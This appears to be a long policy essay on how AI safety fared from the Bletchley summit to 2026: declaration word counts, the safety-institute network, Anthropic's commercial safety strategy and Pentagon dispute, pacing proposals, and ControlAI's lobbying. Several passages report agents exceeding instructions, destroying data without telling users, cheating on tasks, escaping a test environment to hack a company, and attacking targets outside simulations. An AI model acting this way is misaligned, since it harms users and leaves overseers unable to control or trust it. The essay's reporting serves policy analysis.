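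Vance ended with a story about holding the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. Such weapons, he said, are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. The comparison fits the misuse of AI but leaves out loss of control, since a sabre does nothing by itself. He allowed that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

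#### Two refusals

The United States and Britain both declined to sign. The official list has 57 countries, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia, although press reports gave the number as 60. Four other countries from the Bletchley summit are also missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

Britain said it agreed with much of the statement. But a government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied it was following the Americans. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, gave the same reasons in almost the same words.

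Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal might undercut Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. Tim Flagg of UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed it because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with.

The United States gave no reasons, and the Law Gazette wrote that the two countries had apparently refused for opposite reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the Americans had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. The published statement mentions the United Nations and the environment but not existential risk, the omission that mattered most to safety researchers. If the report is right, the United States didn't sign even though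 that demand had been met.

### New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 with the aim of sharing AI's benefits widely. The AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) has sections on access to computing, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. It says that "wide-scale adoption" of AI has "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development".

The declaration has no passage on severe risk. In the closest paragraph, on "secure and trusted AI", the governments noted that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures", but they did not name anything that AI should be secure against. The word "voluntary" appears ten times.

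That paragraph opens with a clear version of the adoption argument, that secure and trustworthy AI is "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". Governments can evidently make this argument together without mentioning weapons or loss of control, and it did not bring catastrophic risk into the text. Britain did, however, announce more money for the Alignment Project at the same summit.

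The published list has 89 endorsements, from 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. China, Britain and the United States are on it. Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site, later counted 91 countries and organisations. Nigeria and Turkey are the only Bletchley countries missing from the list of 89, and they may be among the later additions.

Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing in Paris. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer on global governance than the Paris one, and it does not address national security. British ministers may have lowered their standards or decided that a second refusal would achieve nothing. Signing was also easier because the United States signed too.

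### Counting words in the four texts

The table counts words in the main declaration from each summit, excluding headings, footnotes and lists of signatories. The counts include plurals and compounds, so "risk-based" counts as "risk" and "trustworthy" as "trust". "Safe" does not count as "safety", and "adopt" does not count as "adoption".

| Declaration | Words (approx.) | Risk | Catastrophic | Safety | Trust | Growth | Adoption |
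|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 1,135 | 18 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 680 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris, 2025 | 790 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Word counts can mislead. The only use of "adoption" at Seoul refers to a United Nations resolution, and one of the six at New Delhi refers to technical solutions. One of the four uses of "safety" in Paris is in the name of the Bletchley summit. Counting "safety" also misses that the New Delhi signatories preferred the word "security", as British ministers had since 2025.

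The table is most misleading for Seoul because it leaves out the ministers' statement, in which "risk" appears 22 times by the same rule. The drop between the first two summits therefore mostly reflects who signed which document. The later summits had no such second document that would raise their counts. Counts also don't measure commitment, and the 18 mentions of risk at Bletchley created no duty for any company.

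Over the four summits, the governments stopped describing the danger and started writing about adoption. They had always been willing to mention prosperity, and their use of the word "growth" hardly changed. Their use of "trust" rose only slightly.

### What survived outside the declarations

#### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report since the governments at Bletchley commissioned it. An interim version came out for Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. AISI staff make up most of its secretariat.

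The second edition concentrated more on severe risk than the first, at a time when leaders were abandoning the subject. The 2025 report had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these as separate subjects to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier, and quoted the Bletchley Declaration in explaining their choice. They thought careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel.

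They also use the adoption argument, warning in their summary that misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption". They include long chapters on biological weapons and loss of control as well, which shows that the argument can be made without neglecting such risks.

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Every other country at the Bletchley summit nominated a member of the edition's advisory panel, as did Mexico and New Zealand. American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still reviewed it.

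India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords, in which he highlighted tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises to take a certain precaution if its model has a certain ability. The declaration that India negotiated the same month includes neither. India was apparently willing to discuss severe risk, so the declaration may understate what some governments believed.

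The report's weakness is that it can't require anything. It makes no policy recommendations, and governments are free to ignore it.

#### Company commitments

At Seoul, some of the largest AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. These commitments have lasted better than the ministers' own plan for thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, though the companies choose their own thresholds.

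At New Delhi, companies and governments made new commitments, including one to develop tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Such tests could help millions of people whom today's models serve badly, and they may expose safeguards that work only in English. But this commitment mainly concerns product quality, whereas the Seoul commitments were about when a product might be too dangerous to release.

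#### The network that dropped "safety"

The leaders at Seoul also agreed to coordinate their research on AI safety. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Gina Raimondo made the adoption argument at the launch meeting. The network's mission statement described its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

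In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, citing the group's "long-term priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with the pace of AI. It also said that public trust is "vital to AI adoption", and Narayan, the AI minister, said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress".

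The government did not explain why the network dropped "safety" from its name, though MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) mentioned the omission in its headline. The goal of better measurement explains adding "measurement" to the name but not removing "safety". The most likely explanation is that the British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names, and that the Trump administration would find it easier to belong to a network for measuring AI than to one for making it safe. The United States stayed in the network, and Britain became its coordinator.

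The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which includes advice on choosing suitable benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping proper logs and eliciting a model's full ability. Elicitation is important for dangerous capabilities because, if testers give a model poor instructions or too little computing time, it may fail at a task that a determined criminal could get it to do.

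AISI presents the guidance as support for independent evaluators, who promote "trusted adoption". The methods would be equally useful for testing models for biological weapons risks. Canada's institute also published advice that evaluators should disclose as much as possible but withhold data on weapons and cyber-attacks. The change of name therefore doesn't seem to have ended work on severe risk. But although the members agree on how to measure a model, they no longer have ministers who have promised to decide what result would be unacceptable.

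### More countries, or the loss of a forum

India's government regards the summits' shift away from safety as a success. Its public broadcaster's report, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026), called the endorsements a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) also describes growing international engagement in Paris and New Delhi. Bengio is a co-author, so this view is not held only by people who want the summits to focus on something other than safety.

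The number of countries signing the summit declaration rose from 28 at Bletchley to 57 in Paris and 87 in New Delhi. It is unclear whether the emphasis on innovation and impact caused the increase. The host decides whom to invite, and Britain had wanted a small meeting. China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley declaration even though its warning included the word "catastrophic". The declarations were also easy to sign because they imposed no obligations.

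The better example is the United States, which refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. The change of emphasis may have helped bring the United States back, but the agreement it signed contains nothing on severe risk.

Ó hÉigeartaigh holds the opposing view. He wrote that discussions of risk at the Paris summit were "not so much deprioritised as excised". The United Nations, the OECD and the G20 were already working on AI's wider effects and on sharing its benefits, and Bletchley had complemented that work by focusing on advanced capabilities and extreme risks. When the summits took up the wider subjects too, no other meeting of leaders took over that focus.

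On catastrophic risk, the evidence better supports this view. The report and the network survived, but the scientists and officials behind them can only advise and measure. The ministers' plan for thresholds needed another political meeting to complete it, and the next summit did not take it up. The adoption argument probably wasn't the main cause. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself gives more weight to a rapid change in political priorities, which he admits he underestimated.

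He proposed separate talks on the most advanced models instead of trying to refocus the summits on safety. He thought that one event covering extreme risk, economic acceleration and social harms would produce confusion and watered-down agreements, and that the Trump administration might find a narrow security agenda less threatening than broad regulation. The administration's actions against Anthropic's models in June 2026 make the second reason more plausible, since they showed that it would interfere with AI companies over a specific security fear.

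The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The United Nations has also appointed 40 members to its scientific panel. Neither the summit nor the panel deals only with extreme risk. Britain plans to raise AI at the G20 when it chairs the group in 2027.

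## AI companies that sell safety as a commercial advantage

The summits left AI companies free to set their own safety standards. Anthropic has long argued that competition can raise those standards, because a company known for safety attracts talented staff and some customers, which forces its rivals to follow. In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting how its models could be used, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began asking governments to help slow the whole industry down.

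### The race to the top

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company set out to show that a careful AI developer could succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top.

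Selling safety as a commercial advantage applies the adoption argument to a single company. Ministers claim that safety work will increase the total use of AI, while Anthropic claims that it helps a careful company compete against careless ones. Anthropic's claim could be true even if total use did not increase, because customers could just switch suppliers.

Amodei (2026) explains the mechanism in more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where it depends mostly on job applicants. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He adds that a similar thing "sometimes" happens with customers and the media.

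This emphasis makes sense because AI researchers can judge a company's safety work, and the best of them can choose their employer. Someone buying a chatbot for an office can't judge safety work or choose between companies very well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) liked the mechanism but warned that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, and so mislead the other companies.

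Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, to stay true to its mission. If so, that is to the company's credit, but it counts against the idea that safety is profitable, because a company doesn't have to give up revenue for practices its customers reward. He could reply that a reputation for safety costs money at first and earns it back later.

Anthropic's success shows that a company can talk constantly about catastrophe and still sell a great deal of software. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described its AI as the most popular system for global business. In November, investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion on its first day on the stock market, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. But customers may simply have liked the product, so this success doesn't show that the talk, or the safety work behind it,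 brought them in.

There is some evidence that rivals follow a company that promotes safety, but fear explains it at least as well as competition does. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined Anthropic in endorsing a possible pause in AI development. Amodei had been pressing for cooperation since at least 2017, when he worked at OpenAI and hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

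Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia have embraced open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and train on their own data. Olson reports that these models are generally cheaper and that some American companies use them to save money and to avoid depending on a possible competitor. A supplier that competes on safety has to overcome these ordinary business reasons.

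### What buyers notice

Buyers notice when a model is unreliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, such as posts by programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of 3,607 reported incidents, 43 per cent involved an agent doing more than the user had asked, and 17 per cent involved destructive actions. About one in five caused damage that was difficult or impossible to undo. Nobody verified the reports and an AI model sorted them, so the percentages are rough and don't measure how often agents fail. But customers who lose work to an agent have a reason to try another supplier.

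Buyers, however, have little reason to pay for work to prevent catastrophes, for the reasons given in the discussion of insurance, and such work can make a product less useful to them. In 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a less careful supplier's model might have answered those prompts from the start.

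Some problems matter to both customers and safety researchers. An agent that cheats at its task is a nuisance to the customer, and the cheating may also be an early sign of a system that people could not control. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. The commercial case for safety is strongest for problems like this, because a company has to work on them if it wants fewer complaints.

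But ordinary product improvement is easy to present as safety work. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

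Many of the safety tests correlated highly with general capability. For example, more capable models did better on tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, so a company could have raised those scores just by building a bigger model, and then claimed progress on safety. But more capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they contained more of that knowledge. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on goals that general progress in AI does not achieve by itself.

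A test that tracks capability can still measure something that matters. A model that tells fewer falsehoods is safer for a patient who asks it about medicine, whatever the cause of the improvement. The paper's point was about whether safety work should get credit for that improvement. Companies will make models more truthful anyway because customers pay for it, so a safety budget does more good when spent on problems that greater capability doesn't help with or makes worse.

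In September 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside simulated hacking exercises more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had, although nothing in the exercises told it to. The institute tested the model before its release, with its cyber safeguards switched off.

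### Do buyers choose the models that cheat least?

Until recently, most public data on the safety of AI models came from the companies that made them. On 1 December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

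The spread was very wide. The table's figures come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
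| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. At these rates, if a firm gave each model 1,000 such tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 8, Fable 5.2 on about 41 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 628. Models may cheat less often in everyday work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, but customers should still notice differences this large.

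No published sales figures can be properly compared with these scores, and buyers made their choices before the ranking existed. The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic was popular with businesses, and its models rank near the top. But open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, and businesses have still been turning to open models because they are cheap and adaptable.

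Even a strong link between sales and honest behaviour would be hard to interpret. The two companies whose models cheat least are also among the leaders in capability, so customers might choose those models for their capability rather than their honesty. Google's results suggest a similar problem, since customers who choose its smaller, cheaper "Flash" models to save money may get more cheating without knowing it.

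The tracker allows a better test. If buyers care, a company that gets a bad score should lose business over the following months to an equally capable competitor that charges the same, especially for work done by agents. The tracker also measures how often an attacker gets past a model's safeguards against biological weapons, which was 2.9 per cent per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Researchers could compare the effect of these scores on sales with that of the cheating scores. Few firms are likely to change supplier over the difference in biological weapons scores, although it could matter far more to the world.

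The results also give little support to Anthropic's view that it leads other companies to raise their standards. OpenAI clearly outperformed it on this measure. Amodei might call that success, since his stated aim is for rivals to match or exceed Anthropic's standards. But OpenAI may equally have had its own reasons to fix the problem. In July 2026 a group of its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

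### The dispute with the Pentagon

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

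In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic three days to agree.

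Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies whose products could let in spies or saboteurs, or to use a law on essential supplies to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as indispensable to national security.

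Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Anthropic explained its position in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It considered today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and it considered mass surveillance of Americans a violation of their rights. The first reason is an argument about quality that any customer might be expected to welcome, but the Department of War wanted to judge quality for itself.

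The courts have disagreed about the government's response. Lin blocked it in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

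The Pentagon's side reasonably argues that a supplier's restrictions can make military operations less reliable, but this general argument fits Anthropic's limits poorly. Those limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the military used Claude. The appeals court's majority worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders.

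By August the government had conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than similar AI models. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's increasingly hostile statements to the press. According to the adoption argument, customers will trust a supplier more if it takes a firm stand on safety. In this case, Anthropic's stand gave an important customer a reason, or at least an excuse, to trust it less.

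#### What it cost and what it gained

Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent. This was a forecast by a company seeking the court's protection, and Lin's injunction then limited the damage. The ruling describes smaller losses. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

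The government's lawyers also interpreted the designation more narrowly than Hegseth had when he announced it. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for work outside their military contracts. Officials also kept discussing the use of Anthropic's new Mythos model in several sensitive areas, so they evidently still wanted the company's technology.

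The gains are harder to count, since no public figures show how many customers came to Anthropic because of its stand. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic, which is a good sign for a company that hopes to influence its rivals through the people they want to hire. The dispute also didn't prevent a huge stock market launch nine months later.

Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. The message leaked, and he later apologised for it in a statement from Anthropic. The fact that OpenAI wanted to advertise safeguards at all is some evidence of a race to the top. But a supplier that refuses a customer's terms can't raise standards much if the customer has another supplier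 ready.

### Slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei argued that careful work on safety was no longer enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little harm, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

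He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

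1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would need government support because competition between the companies makes it legally difficult.
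3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Only the first step relies on the example of a single company, and even there Amodei wanted the law to bind the rest. To see why, suppose two companies would lose nothing if both waited three months before training a new model, but either would lose £5 billion of business if it waited alone. Even if both sincerely want to wait, neither will without some assurance that the other will too. Customers don't solve this problem, because they would take that £5 billion of business to whichever company didn't wait.

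Amodei writes in the second essay that his theory "remains the same" and that the race to the top is still a powerful force. But he acknowledged in September that commercial incentives can also cause a race to the bottom, and most of what he now proposes is compulsory. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Under his proposals, the government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

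#### A delay of at least six weeks

The second essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei announced in it that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

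*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some launches and would try out a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was therefore a commercial sacrifice rather than an advantage. If Anthropic's lead were three months, for example, the delay would use up half of it.

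Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, were less impressed by the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in their model it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they thought this was a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so when training starts, the company can use what it has learned.

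The 14-day wait looked more useful to them. They estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

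The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later dangerous AI arrives. Six weeks of security work could still prevent theft of the model, and better alignment could make the model less dangerous. But the estimate is discouraging for anyone who hoped that a responsible company could slow the field down by example. Lifland's group wants a full pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

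### Warnings as a sales pitch

Critics have suggested that Anthropic's warnings are a way of selling AI. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of the charge. Some say the warnings advertise the product, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Others say they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which a company wants strict rules in order to keep out competitors.

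Alexander replies that independent experts are just as worried as company leaders. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI at the risk of losing $2 million in shares. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology.

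This is a convincing answer to the claim that Amodei invented the danger to sell software. Investors' reaction also makes it less plausible that the warnings were advertising, since share prices around the world dipped after the companies endorsed a possible pause. Anthropic's share prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but that is weaker evidence of sincerity because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

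Alexander's reply is weaker against critics who accept that Amodei is sincere. The investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere, but thought his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. A slowdown agreed by the leading companies could also preserve their lead, as David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objected to letting the leading company help set the pace of AI development.

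Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. He wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed every rule. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. But a trillion-dollar company can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can. Amodei also named METR as a possible evaluator, and critics point to METR's many financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

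The critics have interests too. Restrictions on open models would hurt companies that sell or use them, and investors may own shares in Anthropic's competitors. Vance warned in Paris about companies that ask for rules, but the motives of companies or critics don't determine whether a rule is needed. A rule that requires outside testing is better judged by who chooses the testers, whether small companies can afford them, and whether Anthropic would fail if it deserved to.

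### The break with former allies

Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic now comes from people who share its fears about AI. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of its stock market debut to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September because he thought it was gambling with people's lives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

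Their reasoning follows from Amodei's admission that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how good the leading company's practices are. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's are still far from adequate, so he sees little benefit in a strategy that encourages rivals to copy both its caution and its speed.

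Former employees also told Nolan that Anthropic has sometimes struggled to maintain its safety culture as it has grown to more than 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Its new shareholders may test that commitment if Anthropic delays another model, because the delay could cost them money.

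## Campaigners who warned of catastrophe directly

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, was telling British lawmakers that AI could wipe out humanity while ministers and companies argued that safety would help AI spread. By July 2026 more than 125 lawmakers had backed its campaign. In September a Labour MP put ControlAI's draft law before Parliament, but the government refused to support it.

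### A 45-minute briefing on extinction

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how the campaign began. As a policy adviser at ControlAI, García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

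ControlAI first looked for lawmakers interested in AI. This was slow, so its advisers also wrote to people they had no connection with and kept writing until they got an answer. About 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Few had staff with time to study it. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

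García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. The advisers started instead with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They handed over the list of signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To explain the concern, they said that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they don't really understand how the systems work, and that companies are now building agents as well as tools. They could also point to tests by Apollo Research in which models schemed.

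ControlAI compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. Ministers like the aircraft comparison too, but ControlAI concludes from it that approval should be compulsory.

The advisers also quoted Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He was evidently willing to raise the risk in public, although his press release on AISI's new name left it out.

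Some listeners remained unconvinced. One staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others doubted that a government that had failed to clean up social media could manage something as powerful as AI.

### How ControlAI counted success

Parliamentarians are usually polite, so García Martínez gave little weight to compliments and looked for actions, such as introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event. The main measure was public support for the campaign, which meant acknowledging the concern that AI could cause extinction and calling for rules on the most advanced systems. One in three of the lawmakers signed up, though people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

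The result doesn't show that warning of extinction works better than talking about growth or security, because ControlAI didn't try those arguments on a similar group. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are also probably easier to persuade than those who ignore the email.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer measured the effect of briefings on about 75 legislators in a southern American state, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random. If legislators are then more likely to support the bills they were briefed on, the briefings are the likely cause. ControlAI met about as many people, but it gave them all one message on one subject, so its meetings don't allow the same comparison.

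Support kept growing after the first briefings. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported support from over 100 parliamentarians, led by figures including the former defence secretary Des Browne. It also named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as one of ControlAI's backers. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported more than 125 parliamentarians.

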